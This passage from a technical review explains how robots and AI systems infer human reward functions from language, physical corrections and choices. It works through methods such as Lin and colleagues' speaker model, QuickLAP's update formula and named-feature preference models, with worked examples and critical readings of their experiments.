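The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each, then had another 148 people each teach one of three artificial learners. The literal learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic one 42.8%. The third, a small neural network that predicted the weights directly from the message and the robot's behaviour, reached 35.0%. It often misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. Human learners averaged 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores.

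The two assumptions about speakers therefore added about eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. They suit a game with a few easily named objects, and the researchers tuned the strength of the assumptions to that game. In a kitchen, a person who doesn't mention the smoke alarm has not implied that it is worthless. The treatment of praise can also fail. Teachers in the game tended to describe objects at first and switch to praise as the learner improved. Someone who says "good job" because a poor attempt was better than the last one will mislead a program that takes praise as a measure of absolute value.

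### A speaker with two aims

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model the speaker's choice of words. Their example is a customer who tells a booking agent "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The choice of flight alone fits a customer who likes JetBlue or one who likes expensive flights. But a customer who likes expensive flights could have asked for "the expensive flight", so the wording makes a preference for JetBlue more likely.

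In their model, a speaker wants the listener to pick the right flight now and also to learn something useful for later bookings:

P(remark | w, options) = α × P_action(remark | w, options) + (1 − α) × P_reward(remark | w)

P_action is high when the remark would lead a listener to the best flight under w, while P_reward is high when the remark describes w well, whatever flights are available. The constant α sets how short-sighted the speaker is, and Lin and colleagues fix it at 0.5.

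An invented example shows how the two parts combine. A customer can choose between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. The customer likes JetBlue, likes expensive flights or likes cheap ones, with equal prior probability. They can identify a flight equally well by its airline or its price. When describing their taste, they choose the right phrase 70% of the time and each of the other three phrases 10% of the time. The customer says "the JetBlue flight".

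| Customer likes | P_action | P_reward | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBlue | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Expensive flights | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Cheap flights | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On the next trip the JetBlue flight is the cheap one, and the customer again asks for "the JetBlue flight". The likelihoods for the two price hypotheses swap, and the probability that the customer likes JetBlue rises to 0.92. The same words imply something different about price because the options have changed, which a system that used only the sentence would miss.

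To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected FLIGHTPREF, a set of 2,568 remarks from 813 games between paired online workers. One player received a random list of preferences over eight flight features and described the best of three flights. The other could book a flight or ask for another description, and lost four times as many points for a wrong booking as they gained for a right one. Some players described only the flight in front of them ("i like the flight that is $64"), while others tried to explain their preferences in full.

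The researchers then measured how often the inferred weights picked the best of three flights in 1,000 new sets, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Accuracy was 52.8% with P_action alone, 57.8% with P_reward alone, and 59.1% with both. Perfect knowledge of three randomly chosen features out of eight would give 60.2%.

Context therefore improved on the words alone by only 1.3 points, although the difference was statistically significant. The benefit grew over a game, as people kept mentioning the same few strong preferences while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features. The test set was the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary customers would probably be harder to understand.

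The fixed α is a weakness because a remark like "the cheap JetBlue flight" may express a lasting taste or just identify a flight. Choosing the better of the two single-part models after each remark would have raised accuracy to 62.9%, but that requires knowing the true weights. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) addresses a closely related problem, in which speakers use instructions when they care about the next action and descriptions when they care about a longer period, or "horizon". A listener who assumes the wrong horizon can misjudge the reward, and inferring the horizon together with the reward reduces this risk.

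### Corrections as imagined comparisons

A correction such as "move farther from the stove" gives the direction in which a trajectory should change. Yang and colleagues use this to turn the correction into a comparison that the Bradley-Terry model can handle. They train one neural network to turn trajectories into vectors and adapt a language model, T5, to do the same for sentences. The training data consist of pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. After training, the vector for "farther from the stove" points roughly from trajectories near the stove to trajectories farther away.

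When a person makes the remark about a trajectory with features φ, the program adds the remark's numbers ψ. The sum φ + ψ gives the features of an imagined trajectory like the real one but farther from the stove. The program then records that the person prefers the imagined trajectory to the real one and to those that other remarks would have produced, such as a faster one.

Yang and colleagues fit a single neural reward function to these comparisons, but a Bayesian calculation shows what each comparison contributes. Suppose the weights on distance from the stove and speed are (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.2, 0.8), with a uniform prior and β = 1. Each possible remark corresponds to an increase of 1 in one feature.

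| Weights (distance, speed) | Probability that "farther" beats the present motion | Posterior | Probability that "farther" beats "faster" | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The first comparison has little effect because all three hypotheses favour more distance. Most of the information comes from the person's decision to mention the stove instead of the speed. Yang and colleagues found that using both kinds of comparison also worked better in simulation than using either alone.

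When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the imagined comparison between φ + ψ and φ gives the same difference in reward for every φ. A robot would therefore learn exactly as much from "farther from the stove" when it was already two metres away as when it was touching the stove, although the first case suggests a much stronger wish for distance. The neural reward function can avoid this problem because it need not be a weighted sum.

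Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, solve the problem for weighted sums by writing a likelihood for the remark. The probability of a remark is proportional to ψ · (φ* − φ), where φ* stands for the features of the person's ideal trajectory. "Farther from the stove" is therefore likely when the ideal trajectory is much farther from the stove than the present one, and unlikely when the robot is already about far enough away. The product is negative for remarks that point away from the ideal, so the formula can't give a valid probability for them as written.

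They use the resulting posterior only to decide which trajectory to show next. The final reward function is a neural network fitted to imagined comparisons. In simulation, a version that used the posterior mean directly did worse, because its estimates fluctuated as the program drew new samples each round.

The main test with people used a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Ten participants taught it through 20 comparisons and through 20 remarks; half started with comparisons and half with remarks. Their survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for remarks, and each answer took 11.3% less time even though they had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. They also gave higher ratings to the behaviour the robot learned from remarks. But more of them found comparisons convenient (eight) than remarks (six). All these figures are rough because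 there were only ten participants.

Preparing the robot for this one task took 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences. In the two simulated environments, the trained networks matched a remark to the right direction of change in 84.9% and 82.9% of test cases, so about one remark in six would have produced a reversed comparison. The system cannot handle objects that were absent from the training data. It is also designed for remarks that each concern one feature, and Hirota and colleagues give "Be careful around that stove" as an example of ordinary speech it can't yet use.

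### Free text into labels

A general-purpose language model can translate remarks without any such training. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) give GPT-4o the person's comment, the trajectory and the positions of nearby landmarks. They prompt it to first classify the comment as an evaluation or a suggestion. The model then returns a list of individual states, such as squares on a grid, each labelled good or bad.

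In the main experiment, an agent had to follow a hidden path across a grid with furniture on it. One participant wrote "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." GPT-4o can translate the first half into the label "good" for square b3, just above the clock. For each square, the program uses a beta distribution to represent its uncertainty about the probability that a label there will be good, starting with an average of 0.5. One good label raises the average to 0.75, a second raises it to 0.83, and a bad label after the first would bring it back to 0.5. The agent then takes the route with the highest total.

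The labels can refer to squares that the agent has never visited, which neither praise nor a comparison of two past routes can do. A single comment from participants with suitable instructions reduced the agent's error by 42%, more than true rewards for the visited squares did. However, without features, the agent cannot apply what it learns about one square to any other, so a comment about a clock in one room will not help in the next.

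In the experiment, 26 participants gave four pieces of feedback for each path. Some received a short list of instructions to refer to landmarks or numbered steps and to avoid mentioning the target path, earlier attempts or movements such as "turn right".

| Feedback | Agent follows the whole path exactly |
|---|---|
| Free text, with instructions | 25.5% |
| Free text, without instructions | 0% |
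| Comparisons | 0% |
| Overall verdicts such as "horrible" | 0% |
| True reward for each visited square | 25.0% |

Without the instructions, free text was no better than comparisons even on the more forgiving measure of how many steps left the path (p = 0.55). Many participants wrote things like "follow the gray path", but the agent could not see it. A stronger language model can't recover a location that is missing from its prompt. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues ran the same comments through six other models, and without instructions the best of them succeeded in only 8.8% of cases. With instructions, success ranged from 9.8% for GPT-3.5 to 31.4% for a reasoning model. These models are now old, and newer ones might at least detect when a comment contains nothing usable.

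The row for overall verdicts is meant to represent the method of Sumers and colleagues but is a weak version of it. Participants in that condition had to say only how good or bad the whole route was, so they gave none of the descriptions and suggestions that the original method can also interpret. The result therefore shows that detailed comments are more useful than verdicts, but not that language models interpret detailed comments better than the older method would.

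Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also report good results with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube. With the cube, ten comments were enough to produce a pattern that training on the true reward failed to reach. One of the researchers wrote all the comments for these tests and knew what the language model needed, so the results show what is possible with an expert teacher.

### What an explicit speaker model is worth

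Lin and colleagues compared modelling the likelihood, P(L | w), with estimating P(w | L). Their network scores how well each pairing of weights and remark fits. To get P(L | w), they divide the score for the actual remark by the total for all the remarks a person with those weights might have made. In one alternative, they skipped this step and converted the scores straight into probabilities over weights. In another, they trained the network to predict the weights from the remark. These alternatives reached 53.6% and 52.7% accuracy respectively, against 59.1% for the full model. They used only the description part of the model, so the fairer comparison may be with the 57.8% that this part achieved alone, which is still at least four points higher.

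The division matters because some people could have said many other things. A customer with strong views on five features might mention any of them, so they are less likely to mention JetBlue than someone who cares about nothing else. This result supports the likelihood view, but it comes from small networks trained on a few thousand remarks. A large language model that estimates P(w | L), as in MAPLE, may have learned from its far larger training data to account for what people leave unsaid, but none of these experiments tests that.

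An explicit speaker model can also be checked separately from the rewards it helps to infer, whereas an elicited prior has no separate part to test. Researchers can compare the remarks the speaker model predicts with those people actually make, or remove one assumption and measure how much worse the results get, as Sumers and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did.

However, someone has to build the speaker model, and each of the first three designs needed new labels, remarks or trajectories for its own small domain. Using a language model as translator replaces most of that work with a prompt, although Martín-Urcelay and colleagues still had to write a new one for each environment. The translator also makes mistakes. With instructions, 70.6% of its labels were correct. When the researchers compared five models, labels that all five agreed on were correct 84% of the time, versus 43% for labels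 that only one model produced. Keeping only the labels that most models agree on would therefore remove many errors, but would require more computation.

Translation also loses some of what the likelihood was meant to capture. The beta distributions treat each label as an observation and ignore what else the person might have written. *QuickLAP* likewise replaces the probability of the sentence with the probability of a change in weights proposed by a language model. The translator may also add its own assumptions about people to the evidence. To interpret "Be careful around that stove", it has to choose between more distance, less speed or both as the speaker's meaning, and it will probably rely on general knowledge of kitchens. If the designer has also used a language model to set the prior, the system counts that knowledge twice and becomes more confident than the remark justifies.

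## Combining speech with physical corrections in one update

A designer can also use a language model in both the prior and the likelihood. *QuickLAP*, which Jordan Abi Nader, David Lee and colleagues at MIT presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, does this for remarks that accompany physical corrections. In a physical correction, a person turns the steering wheel or pushes the robot arm while the machine is acting.

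Suppose a self-driving car approaches roadworks and the passenger steers away from the cones. The new path is farther from the cones, but it is also off the centre of the lane and closer to a puddle. A program given only the steering can't tell which of these changes the passenger wanted, so it adjusts the weights of all three features. If the passenger also says "Stay away from the cones!", the words single out one of them. They don't specify how much distance is enough, and "Stay away!" alone wouldn't name the object, but the steering gives some indication of both.

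Abi Nader and colleagues write the posterior as

P(w | correction, remark) ∝ P(correction | w) × P(remark | correction, w) × P(w)

The middle term allows the remark to depend on the correction. This is more realistic than treating the two as independent given the weights, because people usually speak to explain what they are doing with the wheel.

### Two calls to a language model

Each time the person intervenes, the program sends two requests to GPT-4o. Both contain the person's words and a list of features, with how much the correction raised or lowered each one. The driving experiments use up to six features: keeping to the desired speed, staying centred in the lane, staying on the road, and distance from cones, from other cars and from puddles.

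In response to the first request, the language model marks each feature 1 if the remark concerns it and 0 if it doesn't. This list is called the attention mask. The prompt includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if the correction changed it a lot. Abi Nader and colleagues reason that people tend to correct one aspect of behaviour at a time, so someone who says "slow down near schools" implicitly accepts the car's lane and route.

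The other request is for how much each weight should shift, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each shift. For "Stay away from the cones", the language model should output a large shift for cones with high confidence. For "Stay away!" near both a cone and a puddle, it should output smaller shifts with less confidence.

The update then uses the proposed shift in place of the sentence, treating the shift as a noisy measurement of the difference between the person's true weights and the robot's current ones.

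### Deriving the update

The calculation is the same for every feature. Let x be the change in the feature's weight. It depends on four numbers:

- D is the change in the feature caused by the physical correction, or its total along the corrected trajectory minus its total along the planned one.
- m is the shift proposed from language.
- s is the variance assigned to that shift, which is small when the language model's confidence is high.
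- L is the precision of the prior (1 divided by its variance), which is low for features in the mask and high for the rest. In earlier formulas, L stood for the person's remarks.

The likelihood of a correction rises exponentially with the reward it adds and falls with the effort it takes. The effort doesn't depend on the weights, so it drops out, and the correction contributes D × x to the log posterior. The prior is a bell curve around the current weight, and the language likelihood is a bell curve around the proposed shift. Together they give

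log posterior = Dx − Lx²/2 − (m − x)²/(2s) + constant

The most probable change is where the slope of this curve is zero:

D − Lx + (m − x)/s = 0

Multiplying by s and solving for x gives the update:

change in weight = (s × D + m) / (L × s + 1)

The program computes this without sampling or search. If the person says nothing, s is effectively infinite and the change is D/L, the standard update for physical corrections. If the language model is completely confident, s is zero and the change is m.

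Take a correction with D = 0.4 and a proposed shift of m = 1:

| Case | L | s | Part from the correction | Part from the remark | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear remark | 1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Vague remark | 1 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Feature outside the mask | 100 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.04 |

The correction alone would have changed the weight by 0.40. Adding a clear remark more than doubles this change, while adding a vague one increases it only slightly. The weight of a feature outside the mask hardly changes, even though the correction and the proposed shift are the same.

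The formula also handles speech that contradicts the physical correction. One participant in the experiments told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake, which makes D negative. With D = −0.4 and a clear remark, the change is 0.72, so the remark outweighs the mistaken steering. With a vague remark, the change is −0.12, which is still in the wrong direction but smaller than the −0.40 from the steering alone. However, if the language model confidently misinterprets a remark (m = −1, s = 0.25), a good correction of 0.4 becomes a change of −0.72.

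### Settings that the formula does not show

Some of the *QuickLAP* settings make the method behave differently from the worked cases. In the experiments, L was about 1 for features in the mask and about 1,000,000 for all others, so the mask practically determines which weights can change. If the language model leaves a feature that the person cares about out of the mask, neither the correction nor the remark can noticeably change that feature's weight.

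To keep the learning stable, the program also limits the language shift to five times the size of D, so a remark has no effect on a feature that the correction left unchanged. If a driver steers round a cone at constant speed and adds "and slow down", the weight on speed does not change.

The update also keeps only the most probable weight and discards the spread of the posterior. In the worked cases, the posterior variance would be 0.2 after the clear remark and 0.8 after the vague one. But the mask sets the variance from scratch at the next intervention, so the estimate is as easy to change after ten clear remarks as after one vague one. This helps if people change their minds, but QuickLAP doesn't accumulate certainty as B-REX and MAPLE do, and it doesn't record which weights are still uncertain.

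### Whether one remark counts twice

The same words determine both the mask, which sets the prior, and the shift, which enters the likelihood, so the program may count one piece of evidence twice.

Abi Nader and colleagues reply that the mask "modulates only the prior, avoiding double-counting in the likelihood". They say the robot starts with a mixture of priors, one for each possible mask, because it doesn't yet know which features the person is thinking about. The person's remark then selects one of these priors. They compare this to an earlier method in which a hidden variable selects a prior suited to the task.

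The reply is convincing about the direction of the update. The mask changes the width of the prior but not its centre, so the remark pushes the weight only once, through m. Separating the two requests also limits the damage from a single error. A mistaken shift has almost no effect on a feature outside the mask, and a feature wrongly included in the mask moves only about as far as the physical correction alone would move it, if confidence in its shift is low.

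The approach handles uncertainty less convincingly. If the remark is equally likely to concern a feature or not, D is 0.4, and the language model proposes no shift, averaging over both possibilities gives a change of about 0.21. But the mask has to be 1 or 0, so the program makes a change of either 0.40 or nothing. Errors in the mask and the shift are also likely to occur together, because the same language model produces both from the same words. If it wrongly takes "that thing" to mean the puddle, it will probably include the puddle in the mask and propose a confident shift for it.

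The physical correction is more likely to be counted twice than the remark. It enters the formula as D, but both prompts also list the feature changes it caused, and the weights shown in the request for shifts already include a physical update. If the language model proposes a large shift partly because the person steered hard, the formula adds D to a number that already reflects the correction. The exact term P(remark | correction, w) would account for this overlap, but the bell curve that replaces it doesn't contain the correction. The error may be small when the remark is clear, since D then contributes only 0.08 of the 0.88.

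When Abi Nader and colleagues removed the correction from the prompts, errors were much higher because the language model could not infer what "Careful!" referred to.

### Simulated speakers

To measure error, the researchers scaled the learned and true weight vectors to length 1 and averaged the squared differences between their entries. Like the cosine distance in the MAPLE experiments, this measures only errors in the relative importance of the features.

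The first experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to carry a block to a goal region without hitting a green block on the direct path. Avoiding the obstacle also moved the arm away from the goal, so the correction alone was ambiguous. The remarks included "Avoid the obstacle", "Go left" and "AHH!" The error was 0.102 with corrections only, 0.043 with language only and 0.044 with both.

The "language only" version still requires a physical correction. It removes D from the update formula, but the language model's prompt still includes the feature changes. The result therefore shows that the language model could already extract the necessary information from the correction, not that speech was enough by itself.

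The driving simulations used four environments, with four interventions in each run:

| Environment | Corrections only | Corrections with mask | Full QuickLAP | Reduction from corrections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, a cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several cones, puddles and cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

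The best result, 0.08, is the least certain. Its reported standard error is 0.109, but the standard error of non-negative numbers can't be larger than their mean, so this figure must be a different statistic or a mistake.

The improvement is much smaller in the two environments with other cars, probably because the remarks taught the robot nothing about the simulated person's largest weight there, which was on distance from cars. All six remarks in the driving simulations were about avoiding cones.

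The "corrections with mask" column shows the effect of the prior alone. Averaged over the four environments, the mask alone reduced the error from 0.51 to 0.37, and adding the shifts reduced it to 0.21. In the arm task, the mask alone barely changed the error (0.100 against 0.102). Most of the benefit therefore came from the likelihood, where the language model proposes what the weights should be, rather than from its choice of relevant features.

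More specific remarks worked better, but even vague ones helped. The average error was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 with "Be careful". After one intervention, QuickLAP had a lower error than either of the versions without language shifts had after four.

Here too, removing the physical term D from the formula made little difference. In the four-lane environment, the error was 0.202 with language only and 0.206 with both language and physical corrections. Judging by the simulations, a designer could have dropped D.

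### Experiments with people

Twelve expert users then watched a target trajectory and taught it to the simulated arm, moving the arm with a 3D mouse and explaining their corrections into a microphone. Both versions with language outperformed corrections alone, and their errors were similar to each other, as in the simulations.

In this pilot study, capturing the audio took about a second, transcribing it took one to two seconds, and each of the two requests took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds. A remark therefore took roughly three to six seconds to have an effect, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 40 to 80 metres in that time. Abi Nader and colleagues describe the learning as "real time" and expect that smaller models and faster transcription could cut the delay to under a second.

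The main study had 15 non-expert users, who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. They came from the local campus community, and many had a technical background, so they were probably more comfortable with the task than the general public. Each participant used all three methods, one in each of the three more complex environments, in a varied order. For each method, they watched the desired driving, gave feedback, and watched what the car had learned. They rated each method on a seven-point scale, then ranked the three, with 3 as the best rank.

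| Measure | Corrections only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the learned weights | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understandability | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaborativity | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Ease of use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictability | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Average rank | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

The combined method had significantly lower error than corrections only (p = 0.040) and language only (p = 0.015), and participants ranked it significantly above both. It also scored significantly higher on understandability than corrections only (p = 0.023). Language only had most of that advantage too, so people seem to have felt better understood mainly because they could talk.

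The name of this rating is misleading. Its two questions asked participants whether the robot had understood how they wanted to do the task and whether it had learned from their corrections. A high score means that participants felt understood by the robot, but their own understanding of it was not tested. They saw the car's behaviour but did not have to interpret its weights or predict what it would do on another road.

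The evidence for collaborativity is weaker than the researchers suggest. They report a significant difference between the combined method and corrections alone (p = 0.029). But the preprint gives F(2, 28) = 2.714 and p = 0.048 for the overall test across the three methods, and that F corresponds to a p of about 0.08. The published version omits the overall test. The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant, and both ratings were below the midpoint of the scale for all three methods. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had to use the same steering-wheel interaction to start every kind of feedback.

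### Why physical input mattered with real speakers

The simulated remarks all said to avoid the cone, and most of them referred to an obstacle that the language model could identify from the feature changes. Real drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which describes a manoeuvre instead of a reason. The car's reward function has no feature for being in the right lane. Its lane feature measures only how well the car stays centred in its current lane, so the remark doesn't indicate which weight should change.

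The physical term, D, matters more when speech is vague. Without it, the change in weight is m / (L × s + 1). In the worked example, leaving out D reduces the change only from 0.88 to 0.80 for the clear remark, but from 0.52 to 0.20 for the vague one.

This works only if the language model assigns low confidence to vague remarks. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the confidences are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that high confidence goes with small errors. They did not test the effect of deliberately changing the confidence values, and they don't report which values the language model gave for the drivers' remarks. Their explanation fits the results, but another is possible. If the language model responds to "move to the right lane" by including only lane alignment in the mask, the steering can't change the weight on cones, however low the confidence. Such mistakes may partly explain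 the large gap between simulated and real results.

The physical signal can also help the language model interpret speech before the program applies the formula. One participant mispronounced "cone" as "coin". The language model interpreted the word correctly because the prompt described a scene with a cone and no coin.

In the expert pilot, the physical term made little difference, perhaps because the experts knew to talk about obstacles and goals. Since the experts were also real people, this suggests that the important difference is how people speak, not just whether they are real. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experts controlled a robot arm and the non-experts drove a car.

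*QuickLAP* reports in its abstract that it reduces reward-learning error "by over 70%" in the manipulation and driving simulators. Compared with learning from corrections alone, that figure holds in the two simplest driving environments, but the average reduction was about 59% across all four and 56% in the manipulation task. With non-expert users, the error fell from 0.58 to 0.46, or roughly 21%.

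Some of this gap comes from the choice of environments, because the non-expert study left out the single-cone road, where the method had worked well in simulation. In the three environments the study used, the simulated reduction averages about 54%, still more than twice the improvement with real drivers. However, the two experiments may also have differed in how many corrections the robot received.

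Even the 21% comes from a test that was favourable in that every participant taught a behaviour the researchers had chosen and demonstrated. This gave the researchers a true weight vector for comparison. People who are working out their own preferences as they drive may give less consistent corrections and vaguer explanations. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no single best behaviour for everyone and leave those tasks to future work.

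## The language model supplies the features and people supply the weights

MAPLE and QuickLAP both need a language model to judge how much a feature matters to a particular person. Some evidence so far suggests that language models are weak at this. In *Residual Reward Models*, the language model chose good features but bad trade-offs, and Arcanjo and colleagues often gained little from telling a language model about the person.

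A more cautious design uses the language model only to supply the features. The model lists what people tend to care about when they choose a route or a film, and each person's choices determine the weights. The model needs no information about the person, so it can produce the list before that person gives any answers.

A good list of features matters because any two options differ in far more ways than a person considers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. The student probably liked the small classes and probably didn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. People infer this easily, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to raw embeddings treats both differences as equally plausible reasons. Language models have learned similar common sense from text, and the "weights to words" method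 extracts it as a short list of named features.

### From pairs of options to named features

The method starts with a collection of options in one domain, such as 100 films. A short text gives each film's title, genres, director, cast and plot, and an embedding model converts the text into 4,096 numbers. Five stages follow:

1. The program draws 100 pairs of options. Some pairs have similar embeddings and others have very different ones, so the sample includes both fine and coarse distinctions.
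2. For each pair, a language model writes five reasons to choose one option and five to choose the other, which makes about 1,000 reasons in all. The prompt asks for general tastes that would apply to other pairs too, such as "Values historical authenticity and period detail".
3. The language model merges the reasons into about 50 themes and condenses these into 10 or 15 features. Each feature has a name, a description of its low and high ends, and a sketch of the sort of person who would prefer each end.
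4. For each feature, the language model compares pairs of options and judges which has more of it. It judges every pair twice with the order reversed, and the program keeps only the consistent judgments. A separate Bradley-Terry model for each feature turns these judgments into a score for every option.
5. For each feature, the program finds a direction in embedding space. This is a list of 4,096 coefficients that, multiplied by an option's embedding and added up, approximates the option's score.

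The last stage uses ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty, infinitely many directions would fit the scores of 100 films. Once the program has the directions, it can score a new film from its embedding without another request to the language model.

The prompt in the third stage rules out contrasts such as "humour versus horror", because some people enjoy both and a single scale would count liking one as disliking the other. The resulting film features include emotional depth, humour, suspense and family-friendly content. For moral dilemmas, they include moral integrity, privacy, tradition and financial prudence. A language model with 32 billion parameters carries out every step, and processing a new domain takes about four hours on four data-centre GPUs.

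### Estimating one person's weights

When a person chooses between two options, the program calculates how much they differ on each named feature and ignores every other difference. It then finds the weights w that minimise

loss(w) = −Σ log P(choice | w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

The sum runs over all the person's choices, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which is large when the weights make the actual choices improbable. The second term penalises large weights. The third pulls the weights towards w̄, a vector that the program builds from the person's own edits.

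After each choice, the program collects these edits by showing the person three of the features on which the options differ most, each with a statement of what the choice seems to imply, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one interface, the person affirms or removes each statement. In the other, they can change it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program turns each response into a number, with zero for a removed statement, and averages the numbers for each feature. It then scales the averages so that w̄ has the same length as the weights fitted to the choices alone, which means the edits affect the relative importance of the features but not the overall scale.

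In Bayesian terms, minimising this loss finds the peak of a posterior. The two penalties combine into one bell-curve prior, centred on w̄ × μ/(λ + μ) and with precision λ + μ. The constant μ determines how strongly the edits influence the weights. The centre of this prior comes from the person, whereas in MAPLE it comes from a language model. The program keeps only the peak, so it doesn't report how uncertain the weights are.

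Suppose a viewer picks a film that scores one unit higher than the alternative on both humour and action. With λ = 0.1 and no edits, both weights are 1.06, because the choice doesn't show which feature mattered more. The viewer can resolve this without another comparison by affirming the humour statement and removing the action statement, which changes w̄ to (1.50, 0). The weights on humour and action are then 1.36 and 0.61 with μ = 0.1, and 1.51 and 0.15 with μ = 1.

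The statements come from the same choices that enter the first term of the loss, so the program may count the same evidence twice. Someone who affirms every statement without reading it adds no information, but the program still pulls the weights further in the direction of the choices. The experiments had no condition in which the program affirmed every statement automatically, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from people's corrections and how much from counting the choices twice.

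### Accuracy with real participants

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each participant made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, they left out one choice at a time, fitted the weights to the rest and predicted the missing one.

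About a third of the participants in each study only made choices, which tested the features by themselves. For these people, the researchers compared the ten named directions with ten random directions in the same embedding space. The others also edited statements, and for them the researchers compared the named features with and without the edits. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

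| Comparison | Dilemmas, tuned | Dilemmas, as deployed | Films, tuned | Films, as deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named features against random directions | +8.1 | +7.3 | +6.8 | +4.6 |
| Affirming or removing statements, against no edits | +4.5 | +1.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| Choosing a level, against no edits | +2.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 |

The "as deployed" columns use the values of λ and μ that were in effect during the experiment. For the "tuned" columns, the researchers chose the settings afterwards, always using different participants from those on whom they measured accuracy.

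The named features beat random directions under both settings. The case for the edits is weaker, because affirming and removing statements gave the largest gain on dilemmas but none on films, even though participants preferred the summaries that included their edits. At the deployed settings, only the gain of 1.8 points was statistically significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that they had set μ too high for accurate prediction, and recommend choosing it in any new domain by running a pilot with about 50 people. A designer who skips the pilot should probably expect gains closer to those at the deployed settings.

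The researchers also refitted the weights after every number of choices from 1 to 19, using the deployed settings. Accuracy stayed flat with random directions and rose steadily with named features. With edits, accuracy started well above the version without them, but the two later converged. An informative prior should behave this way, since it matters most when there is little other evidence. The curves don't show that editing saves effort, because they count only choices, and people who edited also had up to three statements to check each time.

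### How much the names contribute

Random directions are a weak baseline because ten of them in a 4,096-dimensional space capture on average only about 0.24% of the variation between options, while the ten named directions capture about 15%. Much of the named directions' advantage might therefore come from using directions along which the options differ, whether or not anyone can name them.

Principal component analysis can be used to check this. It finds the directions along which a collection of options varies most using only the embeddings, so no language model has to generate reasons, and the directions have no names. When Wojtowicz and colleagues replaced the named features with ten principal components, accuracy was about the same on films and somewhat lower on dilemmas. Both methods were clearly more accurate than random directions.

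A standard statistical method achieves much the same accuracy without a language model, so the gains of 8.1 and 6.8 points are mostly not evidence that a language model must supply the features. Using named features did not reduce accuracy, though, even though they captured only 58% as much variation as the principal components on dilemmas and 47% as much on films. The variation they capture is apparently more relevant to people's choices. Names also make editing possible, because people can't say whether they care about an unnamed feature such as the fourth principal component.

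The approach may work less well for responses written by language models, where preference learning has its largest commercial use. In a collection of 50 such responses, 15 named features captured only 6% of the variation, or 14% of what 15 principal components would capture. The features also overlapped heavily. For example, "practicality" was largely predictable from the others, which included "actionability" and "efficiency". The small size of the collection may be part of the problem, since 15 principal components can capture a large share of the variation among 50 points. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test these features on people's choices, so it isn't known whether the low coverage would hurt prediction.

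### Marking variables as irrelevant

When a robot's sensors provide a list of variables, the language model can mark which of them matter. In *Masked IRL*, a robot arm hands a person a coffee mug, and 19 numbers describe the positions and rotations of the gripper and nearby objects. GPT-4o reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The method then trains a neural reward function on demonstrations.

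During training, *Masked IRL* adds random noise to one irrelevant variable at a time and penalises the network if the reward changes. If moving the table changes the reward from 1.2 to 1.5 when only the laptop should matter, that state adds 0.3 to the penalty. This method is softer than setting all irrelevant variables to zero, because the network can still use a variable that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

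Zeroing and the soft penalty both worked well when the researchers supplied perfect marks. With the language model's marks, the soft penalty still helped, but zeroing performed poorly, especially as demonstrations accumulated. QuickLAP's mask is much closer to zeroing, because it keeps the weights outside it almost fixed.

The researchers measured the precision of the marks (the share of marked variables that were relevant) and their recall (the share of relevant variables that the language model marked).

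| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified using a demonstration | 0.71 | 0.88 |

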